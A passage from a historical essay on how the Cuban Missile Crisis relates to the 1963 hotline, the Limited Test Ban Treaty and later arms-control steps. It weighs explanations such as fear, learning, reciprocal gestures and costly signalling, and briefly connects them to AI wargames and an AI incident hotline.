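The results also vary with the game. Intelligence Rising produced agreements more readily than the exercises Abecassis described, where sabotage was common. An agreement can still fall well short of a halt, however. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising found that an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game dramatically. But players can reverse a policy in an afternoon without having to persuade generals, voters or a party congress, so historical evidence is needed to judge whether a crisis has the same effect on governments.

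## The Cuban Missile Crisis and the agreements of 1963

The Cuban Missile Crisis began in the summer of 1962, when Khrushchev secretly started shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could hit the United States from Soviet territory. According to The American Prospect (1994), the four that American intelligence had found in 1961 were all on low alert at a test site. Missiles in Cuba could reach Washington, and they might also deter the United States from invading the island, which American-trained Cuban exiles had tried to invade the year before.

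President John F. Kennedy had warned in September that "the gravest issues would arise" if such weapons appeared in Cuba (University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*). On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites. Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the sites and then invade. He chose a naval blockade to stop further deliveries and announced it on television on 22 October. He called it a "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war.

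Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December. American intelligence never detected them, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) from the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. Some of the warheads were for cruise missiles near the American base at Guantanamo Bay, so an invasion force could have faced nuclear weapons its commanders did not know about.

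### 27 October 1962

Around midday in Washington on 27 October, a U-2 from Alaska lost its way and entered Soviet airspace over Siberia. Its pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, had been collecting radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests. American fighters, each carrying nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles, took off to protect him, according to the Cold War International History Project (2024). According to the National Security Archive's *Missing Over the Soviet Union* (2008), the plane was missing over the Soviet Union for an hour and a quarter, and during that time the Air Force told neither Kennedy nor his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. McNamara heard at 1.41 p.m., 101 minutes after Maultsby had crossed the border. "There's always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word," Kennedy said, according to Military History magazine.

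Twenty-two minutes later, news came that another U-2 was missing over eastern Cuba. A Soviet anti-aircraft missile had shot it down and killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without permission from Moscow. Kennedy's advisers had agreed beforehand to bomb any missile site that shot down a U-2, but Kennedy decided to wait.

That evening, American destroyers near Cuba dropped practice depth charges, about as powerful as hand grenades, to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) explains that the Navy did not know the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, who was on board, later recalled that Captain Valentin Savitsky ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. The National Security Archive calls this part of Orlov's account controversial. Vasily Arkhipov,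 a senior officer with Savitsky on the conning tower, described the night differently at a conference in 1997. His talk implicitly confirms that Savitsky could have fired the torpedo, but how close he came is still uncertain.

Surviving officials from the three countries learned of the danger from B-59 at a conference in Havana in 2002, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Near Disaster in ’62 Missile Crisis Comes to Light*. Kennedy and Khrushchev were therefore in more danger than they knew, and the B-59 incident cannot explain anything Kennedy did in 1963. They did know about the two aircraft, and they had a bad scare. In a letter of 28 October, Khrushchev asked whether the Soviet Union might have mistaken the stray plane for a nuclear bomber and taken "a fateful step" (National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010)).

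### The public settlement and the secret one

On the same evening the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to the Wilson Center, Kennedy offered a promise not to invade Cuba and the withdrawal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey in "four or five months" if the Soviets removed their missiles from Cuba. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls the Jupiter offer a "hedged promise". The next day Khrushchev announced on Radio Moscow that he would withdraw his missiles.

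The public heard only about the promise not to invade Cuba. Within hours of the announcement, Kennedy telephoned three former presidents and deliberately misled them about Turkey, the History News Network reports. When the United States dismantled the Jupiters in the spring of 1963, the State Department told its embassies to avoid any "fallacious comparison" with Cuba (National Security Archive). American officials did not fully acknowledge the bargain until 1989, after Dobrynin disclosed the details.

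For more than 25 years, many people who drew lessons from the crisis believed that Khrushchev had simply given in to pressure. Removing the obsolete Jupiter missiles took little from American security but gave Khrushchev something in return. Because he had to keep this secret, he also had to accept looking defeated.

The leaders had exchanged private letters throughout the crisis. On 30 October Dobrynin advised Moscow to tell Kennedy that it was willing to continue the confidential exchange on other disputes. The most promising of these was nuclear testing, which the two governments had been discussing for years.

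### Test-ban talks before the crisis

Public fear of fallout, the radioactive material that a nuclear explosion spreads, first made a test ban a serious proposal. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini atoll in the Pacific exploded with a force of 15 megatons, almost twice what its designers had predicted, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Soviet Union proposed an end to testing the following year. The U.S. Department of State's history of the negotiations, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, identifies verification, or checking that each side keeps the agreement, as the most persistent obstacle. The United States wanted inspectors, but the Soviet Union maintained that nobody could hide a nuclear explosion.

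In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out which nuclear tests instruments could detect. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts in and around Eurasia and North America could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of those underground down to five kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) notes that their report left open who would run the posts and who would decide when an inspection was necessary.

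The report was still enough to support a moratorium, and from November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing while they negotiated a treaty. The pause lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors, and no crisis on the scale of Cuba had preceded it. The two superpowers were therefore capable of restraint before 1962, but could not sustain it.

New American seismic data soon suggested that secret underground tests would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. The US Air Force had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, but it kept the work so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. Meanwhile, Washington asked for more inspections and Moscow suspected a trick. The negotiators came close to a partial agreement in the spring of 1960, but on 1 May the Soviet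 Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and relations became too hostile for a deal.

Khrushchev ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin and under pressure from his armed forces. The United States resumed testing two weeks later. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest in history. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

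On 27 August 1962 the American and British governments offered Moscow two draft treaties on nuclear testing. The first banned all tests and required inspections. The second banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. The Soviet Union quickly rejected both. Less than a year later it signed a treaty very similar to the second, so the idea for that treaty predated the crisis.

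### Two or three inspections, or eight to ten

Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December 1962 that, with the Cuban crisis over, they should be able to settle the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. He accepted inspections on Soviet soil, which his government had refused a year earlier, but only two or three a year. He believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told Deputy Foreign Minister Vasily Kuznetsov that Washington would accept between two and four. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, which was already a large cut from the previous demand for 12 to 20.

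Dean gave his own version in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963). Kuznetsov had asked him in late October to accept two or three inspections. Dean had answered "emphatically no", but added that the Soviet Union would find Washington reasonable once it accepted the principle of inspections. At their next meeting, Kuznetsov reminded Dean that he had spoken of a "small" number, and Dean explained that he meant nearer eight to ten than two or three. The American interpreter supported Dean's account, but no American record of the first conversation exists. Khrushchev may have believed that he was accepting an American offer.

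The United States based its numbers on a rule of inspecting one in five of the tremors that instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists counted no more than 60 such tremors a year in their country, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there might be 100, which gave 20. Better seismology then allowed Washington to ask for fewer.

The number of inspections strongly affected the chance of catching a secret test. Suppose that instruments record 60 unexplained tremors in a year, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test. Three inspections would give them a 23 per cent chance of catching at least one test, seven would give them 47 per cent, and 12 would give them 69 per cent. Real inspectors could improve these odds by using other intelligence to choose sites, but they might also miss the evidence once there.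 Dean also objected to a very low quota on the practical ground that a government would never want to use its last inspection, so a quota of three would in effect allow fewer.

The two sides met in New York in January 1963. Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator, William Foster, to settle for five inspections, but the Soviet delegates would not discuss any number above three. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection. In April Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that they had moved "from about twenty down to seven" and that the difference should not be impossible to resolve (U.S. Department of State, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963).

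Khrushchev said that the inspectors would be spies, and he had some reason to think so. President Dwight Eisenhower had privately valued inspections as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. A few months before the March conversation, the KGB had caught Oleg Penkovsky, a military intelligence officer who was passing secrets to the West. Inspections would also have exposed how weak the Soviet Union was, as Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs.

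The gap between three and seven inspections was small, but the negotiators also disagreed about how large an area each would cover, who would serve on the teams and which tremors would qualify. Kennedy also had to satisfy the Senate, where critics already thought his terms too soft. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have produced a treaty. Six months after the crisis, both leaders wanted a ban on all tests, but neither could accept the other's way of checking compliance.

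### Kennedy's speech of 10 June

Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev agreed by letter that spring to hold new talks in Moscow. Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June in a speech at American University in Washington, where he also asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union and the Cold War. He argued that enemies could reach agreements because each could rely on the other to keep treaties that served the other's own interest. He also said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not (Kennedy (1963), in *American University Commencement*).

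The pledge was modest, since the United States had finished its latest series of atmospheric tests and Kennedy could order another if the Soviet Union resumed testing. But he made it before Moscow had given anything in return, and against the advice of his Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had argued in April that only testing "in all environments" would preserve American superiority.

The speech drew little attention at home but a warm reception in the Soviet Union, according to American University's *60th Anniversary of Kennedy Commencement Speech*. Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt. The speech improved the atmosphere for talks but did not settle the dispute over inspections, because Kennedy was still asking for a comprehensive ban.

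### The hotline

Ten days later, in Geneva, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. During the crisis, their messages had taken hours to arrive. Dobrynin gave his to a telegraph company's messenger and later recalled that the embassy could only pray the man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

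The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, not a telephone. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) specifies a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link through Tangier. Each government wrote in its own language and supplied the coding tapes for the messages it sent, so neither had to reveal how it protected its other communications. The line opened on 30 August, according to DW's *Ukraine war*.

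The United States had proposed rapid communications between heads of government in April 1962, before the crisis. The Soviet Union proposed something similar in July, but only as part of a plan for general disarmament. After the crisis, both were willing to agree on a hotline separately. Kennedy called it "a limited but practical step". It limited no weapons, so there was nothing to cheat on or inspect, which made it much easier to negotiate than a test ban.

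American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, when the United States explained the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean. The hotline depends on both governments answering, and historians cannot know what would have happened in that war without it. It is one of the models for the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026.

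### Why leaving out underground tests solved the inspection problem

In a speech in East Berlin on 2 July, Khrushchev called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. He had rejected this limited treaty the previous August. It needed no inspections because each country could detect violations from outside the other's territory.

A nuclear explosion in the air produces a flash, a burst of radio energy and a pressure wave that distant instruments can record. It also releases radioactive particles that drift across borders, where aircraft can collect them. No natural event produces these particles, so they prove that a nuclear weapon exploded. Explosions at sea are also hard to conceal because sound travels well through water, and satellites could watch for tests in space.

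When a bomb explodes deep underground, the rock usually traps the radioactive particles and hides the flash, so only the shaking of the ground can be detected from far away. In 1963 seismologists could not reliably tell a small explosion from a small earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site to be certain. Once the treaty left out underground tests, the two governments no longer had to agree on how many inspections to allow or who would be on the teams.

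Leaving out underground tests also satisfied the people who wanted to keep testing. McNamara had pointed out in July 1962 that a ban limited to the atmosphere would let the United States continue underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. The negotiators avoided the inspection problem by not banning the tests that were hardest to detect, and those tests were enough for both sides to keep developing weapons.

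Negotiations opened in Moscow on 15 July, with W. Averell Harriman representing the United States and Lord Hailsham representing Britain. The two men again raised a comprehensive ban. Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offers on inspections and dismissed promises that inspectors would not spy, saying they reminded him of a cat that swore it would not eat mice. He also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two military alliances, which the Western negotiators put off.

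Negotiators took 10 days to write the test ban treaty. It covers peaceful explosions as well as weapon tests, because a government could otherwise claim that a weapon test was an experiment in digging canals. It allows underground explosions unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. A party may withdraw if "extraordinary events" connected with the subject of the treaty endanger its supreme interests. The White House needed such a clause to win over the Senate, and had Chinese tests in mind.

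The foreign ministers of the three countries signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. To secure the Joint Chiefs' support, Kennedy had to promise an "aggressive" programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing and better detection of foreign tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it took effect on 10 October.

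The treaty's largest benefit was to public health. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never tested in the atmosphere again. Burr and Montford cite a later American government study that tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

### Weapons in orbit and fissile material

Two smaller steps followed. On 17 October 1963 the United Nations General Assembly called on all states not to put nuclear weapons into orbit, after both superpowers had said they did not intend to. Neither gave up much, because a warhead in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and is harder to aim than one on a missile. The Soviet Union later deployed a missile whose warhead would enter orbit but come down before completing a full circle, which the wording allowed. The Outer Space Treaty made the ban binding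 in 1967.

On 20 April 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and Khrushchev announced parallel cuts in the production of fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Johnson said American output of enriched uranium would fall by 40 per cent over four years and plutonium output by 20 per cent, including cuts he had already ordered. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would stop building two large plutonium reactors and substantially reduce its production of uranium for weapons. Britain announced a similar policy.

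No treaty backed these promises, and neither government could inspect the other's plants. The United States already had more material than its planned weapons required, so its cuts also saved money. The announcements show that both leaders still wanted to be seen cooperating 18 months after the crisis, but they are weak evidence that either side sacrificed military strength.

### What both sides went on building

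Testing moved underground, where the United States carried out about 45 tests in 1964 and the Soviet Union nine. The United States carried out roughly 700 tests between the treaty and 1992. Some tests on both sides leaked radioactive gas across borders, which could have counted as a breach, but the two governments had a "gentlemen's agreement" not to criticise each other publicly, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013).

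The missile forces grew even more obviously. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) ready to fire during the crisis. Western estimates from the period, which are approximate for the Soviet side, give these totals:

| Middle of the year | Soviet ICBMs | American ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 100 | 424 |
| 1964 | 200 | 834 |
| 1965 | 270 | 854 |
| 1966 | 300 | 904 |
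| 1967 | 460 | 1,054 |
| 1968 | 800 | 1,054 |
| 1969 | 1,050 | 1,054 |
| 1970 | 1,300 | 1,054 |

The number of American intercontinental missiles almost doubled in the year after the test ban and levelled off in 1967. The Soviet number rose 13-fold in seven years. The buildup did not break the agreements of 1963, which restricted where the two countries could test nuclear weapons but not how many they could build.

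Kuznetsov reportedly warned of the Soviet build-up while negotiating the removal of the missiles from Cuba, telling the American representative, John McCloy, that Moscow would keep its side of the bargain but would never let itself be caught like that again. The remark is known secondhand and in more than one wording. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, independently remembered Kuznetsov vowing that the country would "never tolerate such humiliation" again. In Shevchenko's account, published in Time as *Breaking with Moscow*, the military won its argument for more and better missiles because of the crisis, and anyone who objected in later years was asked, "Remember Cuba?"

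Shevchenko's recollection probably overstates how much the crisis changed. Moscow approved development of the R-36 in April 1962, before it sent any missiles to Cuba. The R-36 was one of the two main missiles in the build-up, and Moscow approved the other, the smaller and more numerous UR-100, in March 1963. The Soviet Union was far behind the United States, whose force was expanding fast, so it had reason to build more missiles in any case. But the humiliation made it harder for anyone in Moscow to argue for stopping short of equality. In 1963, the Soviet Union both agreed to limits on testing and committed itself to a much larger nuclear force.

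### China and the bomb

The Chinese government denounced the treaty as "a big fraud" on 31 July 1963, before it was signed in Moscow, and called instead for the complete destruction of all nuclear weapons. Beijing had a direct interest, since it was close to testing its own bomb and a ban would have left the existing nuclear powers with theirs. It also had a grievance, because the Soviet Union had cited the test-ban talks in Geneva when it refused in 1959 to hand over a promised sample bomb.

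By 1963 the Soviet and Chinese governments were quarrelling openly. Chinese envoys led by Deng Xiaoping were in Moscow attacking Soviet policy the same month Harriman arrived. That year the Soviets told the Chinese Communists that the atomic bomb "does not respect the class principle" (*Arms Control*), meaning that it would kill workers and capitalists alike. Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate Beijing.

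Washington had similar hopes. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and China worried him most. His advisers considered bombing its nuclear plants or sending paramilitary forces against them, and they discussed preventive action with officials from Taiwan, according to the National Security Archive (2001). Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would join some kind of action against the Chinese programme. Historians disagree about whether he meant military force, and his instructions do not make this clear.

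Khrushchev did not take up the hints. He told Harriman that China would become "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons. He may have meant it, or he may have been unwilling to plot with the United States against another communist state, whatever he thought of its leaders. The two governments' new cooperation extended to restraining themselves in ways that embarrassed China, but not to working together to stop China from getting nuclear weapons.

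American officials also began to take a calmer view of a Chinese bomb. A State Department study of October 1963 found that it would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its territory (National Security Archive). The department concluded from the same line of analysis that American forces would remain far superior and that "present policies require no change" (*How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China*, The Diplomat, 2017).

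China and France both refused to sign the 1963 test ban treaty. China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964, two days after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power, and carried out 22 more tests in the atmosphere by 1980. France tested about 50 weapons above the South Pacific. A CIA official had predicted in October 1962 that Beijing would go ahead whatever Moscow did. China was far behind both superpowers and had taken no part in writing the treaty, so the treaty gave it no reason to reconsider.

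## Explanations of the change after Cuba

The agreements of 1963 began about eight months after the Cuban crisis, but the timing does not prove that the crisis caused them. Some scholars credit the leaders' fear, a lesson about shared danger, an exchange of small concessions, or signals of good intent. Others hold that the two governments already had reasons to agree, or that Khrushchev gave way to superior force. Each explanation implies something about what should have changed and when, so each can be checked against the record.

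### Soviet moves from August 1962 to April 1964

Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, traced what Soviet diplomats proposed and what Soviet media told the public. They wrote for the US arms control agency a few months after Khrushchev fell. Most of the moves in this table come from their study:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August–3 September 1962 | Moscow offers to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, with an uninspected pause in underground tests while talks continue. The West refuses the pause. |
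| 21 September 1962 | Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko accepts that both superpowers could keep some missiles during the first stage of general disarmament. |
| October 1962 | Cuban Missile Crisis |
| 3–10 December 1962 | Moscow accepts two or three automatic earthquake detectors on its soil. |
| 19 December 1962 | Khrushchev accepts two or three inspections a year. |
| March–May 1963 | Soviet delegates and media attack Western policy, and the test-ban talks stall. |
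| 5 April 1963 | Moscow agrees to a hotline without waiting for general disarmament. |
| June–October 1963 | Hotline, test ban and agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit |
| 13 December 1963 | Khrushchev announces a smaller military budget. |
| Early 1964 | Moscow rejects an American proposal to freeze the numbers of missiles and bombers. |
| 20 April 1964 | Parallel cuts in fissile material |

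The Soviet position was already changing before the crisis. In late August, days after rejecting the two Western drafts, Moscow offered terms that differed from the 1963 treaty mainly by including a pause in underground tests. Clemens and Griffiths found no "immediate or dramatic shifts" in the Soviet position after the crisis.

They also found that Soviet diplomats were often hostile in public while making progress in private. On 26 April 1963, for example, the Soviet delegate in Geneva attacked the Western powers at the same meeting where the American delegate first spoke of a possible agreement on the hotline. Soviet hostility that spring is therefore weak evidence that Moscow had lost interest, though the two sides really were deadlocked over inspections.

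### Fear learned from experience

Cohen (2015) argues in *Fear and Learning in Tehran* that leaders learn the limits of nuclear threats by coming close to nuclear war themselves. Cohen, a political scientist, relies on laboratory experiments in which people who had just felt fear took fewer risks afterwards. The effect is strongest when people believe they have some control over what frightens them. Those who feel helpless see no point in changing their behaviour, and those who feel completely in control don't need to. A leader in a nuclear crisis is between the two, because he can stop escalating but cannot be sure his opponent will. Afterwards he avoids anything that might bring the danger back, including ultimatums and land grabs.

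Cohen developed the theory in a book, *When Proliferation Causes Peace*. Before the scare, leaders can learn the opposite lesson, that threats are safe. According to a review by NIICE, the book claims that nuclear weapons make leaders dangerous as long as their experience suggests this. Khrushchev's son Sergei recalled his father learning that merely mentioning nuclear missiles had "a powerful effect".

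If Cohen is right, behaviour should have changed soon after October 1962, most of all in the leader who started the crisis and in his most dangerous policies. Khrushchev's behaviour fits this well. He did not try to put missiles back in Cuba, and he issued no more ultimatums over West Berlin. During the crisis he told his Soviet leadership colleagues, "We started out and then got afraid". In December he said it would have been insane not to be scared. The earlier remark is better evidence, because by December he had a retreat to justify, and a sensible fear of war sounded better than defeat.

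Fear is a weaker explanation for the agreements, because a frightened leader can stop making threats without signing anything. Khrushchev's offer of two or three inspections restored a position he had first taken in 1960, and he made the offer mainly to help Kennedy win support at home, according to Clemens and Griffiths. He accepted the limited test ban in July 1963, nine months after the crisis.

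Kennedy's behaviour also fits the theory imperfectly. He had been frightened too, but in the summer of 1963 he was still exploring action against China's nuclear programme. Cohen could answer that fear makes leaders avoid only risks that resemble the original one, and China did not yet have a bomb. That reply is reasonable, but it limits the theory, because it means a leader might become very careful about one danger and remain reckless about another.

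### Learning about a shared danger

Governments can also learn in a way that outlasts any one leader's fear. Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, distinguishes two kinds of learning. In simple learning, a government uses new information to choose better means to the same ends, as when it installs safer locks on its warheads. In complex learning, it sees that its aims conflict and revises them, as when it gives up trying to win the arms race. Nye looked at five areas of nuclear policy and found different degrees of learning in each, so progress in one need not mean progress in the others.

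The hotline is a clear case of changed means, because it let the two governments communicate faster without changing what they wanted from each other. There is little sign that Khrushchev's aims changed. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control* notes that he often presented peaceful coexistence as a tool for defeating capitalism, whereas Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, said security between the two powers could only be "mutual". Gorbachev stopped underground tests for about two years without waiting for an agreement. He also let American scientists bring seismic equipment close to Soviet nuclear sites, while Khrushchev had described even a few inspectors as spies.

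Soviet leaders also knew before the crisis that nuclear war would be a disaster for everyone. In 1956 the Communist Party dropped the doctrine that war with capitalism was inevitable. In January 1962 an article in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, argued that all states had an interest in preventing nuclear war and that this required some joint action, yet Khrushchev still entered the Cuban crisis nine months later.

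Khrushchev and Kennedy had not experienced how a war might start without either of them choosing it until the two U-2 incidents of 27 October. Nye's and Cohen's explanations are compatible on this point, because the incidents gave the leaders specific new information and fear made them act on it.

### Small steps and replies

Before the crisis, the American psychologist Charles Osgood had worked out a plan for running an arms race in reverse. He called it GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, and published it as a book in 1962. One country takes a small conciliatory step without waiting for an agreement and invites its rival to reply with a step of its own. If the rival does so, the next step can be larger. Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, set out ten rules, which amount to these instructions:

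- Keep enough nuclear and conventional force to deter an attack, and take steps in different fields so that no single defence becomes weak.
- Announce each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy, and invite a reply without demanding a particular one.
- Carry out each step on schedule, and make it easy for the rival to verify.
- Continue for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing, but take larger risks only if it reciprocates.
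- Do not mix conciliatory steps with threats, because each makes the other less believable.

Osgood thought earlier gestures had failed because neither side followed such a plan. In *An Analysis of the Cold War Mentality* (1961), he complained that governments had not announced their gestures beforehand and had used them as ammunition in the Cold War.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in a 1967 article, "The Kennedy Experiment", that the events of 1963 had tested this kind of strategy. Etzioni's sequence begins with Kennedy's 10 June speech and pledge not to resume atmospheric testing. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and on 15 June Khrushchev welcomed it and announced a halt to strategic bomber production. The hotline agreement followed on 20 June, then the test ban, the agreement on weapons in orbit and an American sale of wheat to the Soviet Union. Osgood considered this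 the only real test of his strategy and judged the replies roughly proportional to the steps that prompted them.

However, several of the replies were under way before the speech. Moscow had accepted the idea of a hotline in April, and Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev had arranged the test-ban talks by letter. According to Clemens and Griffiths, the Soviet Union stopped jamming the Voice of America, the US government's radio station, in May and June, so that change may also have begun before the speech. Bunn (2023) points out in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* that Kennedy's team had also consulted Soviet officials informally beforehand.

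It is also doubtful that Kennedy was following a plan. Bunn says the initiative drew on Osgood's ideas, and the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) says Kennedy knew the book. But according to the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that he had not heard of GRIT until decades later and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. The arms control researcher Sarah Bidgood found the book listed in Kennedy's papers, once with a note that a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan, had sent it. The listings show that a copy reached the White House, but not that Kennedy read it.

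Reciprocity could still have worked without a plan, and some evidence suggests it did. Nobody had negotiated the halt in bomber production. On 21 June, Soviet delegates rejected a Mexican draft treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of space, but in September, after the test ban, Gromyko accepted the same idea. This reversal is the clearest sign that one agreement made the next one easier. Khrushchev later spoke of "a policy of reciprocal example".

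Etzioni thought that the exchange slowed in the autumn because it was succeeding. The Soviet Union had begun to offer initiatives of its own, and Washington had to answer them or lose goodwill. But West Germany objected, and an election year was approaching. The Belfer Center replies that Etzioni overlooked the steps that continued under President Johnson, including cuts in fissile material, military budgets and front-line troops in Central Europe. Because these cuts followed informal consultations, they were closer to unwritten bargains than to the leaps of faith Osgood had in mind.

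Osgood's most demanding rule, to carry on without a reply, went untested because the replies came quickly. The United States also broke the rule against mixing conciliation with threats by adding missiles throughout the period. Bidgood cites another objection, from the scholar Nicholas Wheeler, that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival who behaves well on small matters will do so on large ones, where it has more to gain by cheating.

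### Signals that a hostile state would not send

Andrew Kydd's theory of reassurance addresses that objection. It depends on costly signals, which are steps that a state with hostile aims would not take because it would lose too much. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd showed when such signals are possible, and he developed the theory in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*.

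In the model, two states deal with each other twice, first over a preliminary issue and then over the main one. Each may be trustworthy, in which case it prefers joint cooperation to exploiting its rival, or hostile, in which case it prefers exploitation. Neither knows which kind the other is. The payoffs on the main issue could be:

| Outcome on the main issue | Trustworthy state | Hostile state |
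|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 3 |
| It exploits a cooperating rival | 3 | 6 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| Its rival exploits it | −3 | −3 |

These payoffs are three times those in Yoder and Haynes (2020), *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Suppose each state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is trustworthy. That is too low for cooperation on the main issue, which requires at least an even chance. The preliminary issue has the same payoffs multiplied by *a*, so *a* is the size of the preliminary issue relative to the main one.

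Now suppose both states treat cooperation on the preliminary issue as proof of good intent. A trustworthy state that cooperates has a one-in-three chance of gaining 6a now and 6 later, and a two-in-three chance of losing 3a. Its expected payoff is 2, whatever the size of the first step, compared with only a if it refuses.

If a hostile state imitates a trustworthy one, it has a one-in-three chance of gaining 3a now and another 6 later, when it exploits its rival on the main issue. It has a two-in-three chance of losing 3a, so its expected payoff is 2 − a. If it instead exploits its rival at once, its expected payoff is 2a and it gains nothing later.

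| Size of first step (a) | Trustworthy: cooperate | Trustworthy: refuse | Hostile: imitate | Hostile: exploit at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 6 |

At 0.6, a hostile state still does better by imitating a trustworthy one, since a small sacrifice now gives it the chance of a larger gain later. Cooperation at that level therefore does not show that a state is trustworthy. At 1, a hostile state would rather exploit its rival immediately, while a trustworthy state is still willing to cooperate. Above 2, even a trustworthy state finds the risk too great. The signal works between two-thirds and 2 because both kinds of state lose equally if their rival exploits them, but only the hostile one gives up something it wanted by cooperating.

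Kydd concludes that two trustworthy states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. But the less they trust each other, the smaller the step must be and the more exact its size. If each state thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that the other was trustworthy, the first step in this example would have to be 20 to 25 percent as large as the main issue, and governments cannot measure the stakes of a treaty that precisely.

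Yoder and Haynes tested the model with 321 people, mostly students, who played for money. Cooperation on the main issue was most common after a medium-sized first step, as Kydd predicted. But when trust started at one in three, 60 to 80 per cent of pairs in which both players were trustworthy failed to cooperate, even after first steps of 0.4 to 1. Costly signals helped, but people remained more suspicious than the model predicts.

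Most of the steps taken in 1963 required too little sacrifice to be signals of this kind. Kennedy gave up atmospheric tests after finishing a series of them. Khrushchev stopped building bombers that were already vulnerable to Western air defences. A Soviet government bent on expansion could have signed the test ban and kept building missiles. The withdrawal from Cuba was a real sacrifice, but a hostile leader facing an invasion might have done the same.

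Khrushchev's riskiest signal may have been opening the test-ban talks while Chinese envoys were still in Moscow denouncing his policy, though the quarrel was already so bad that he had less to lose. If the two sides had built much trust, they should have been ready for larger issues, but Moscow's rejection of the missile freeze in early 1964 suggests that they were not. Kydd's main example of reassurance is Gorbachev's retreat from Eastern Europe in the late 1980s, which a hostile Soviet leader would have had strong reasons to avoid.

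### Interests older than the crisis

Both governments had reasons to limit the arms race before the Cuban Missile Crisis. The race was expensive, and voters feared radioactive fallout. Neither superpower wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, and Soviet relations with China were worsening. Satellites were also making it easier to accept limits without inspectors. American satellites had photographed Soviet territory since 1960, and the Soviet Union flew its first reconnaissance satellite in 1962.

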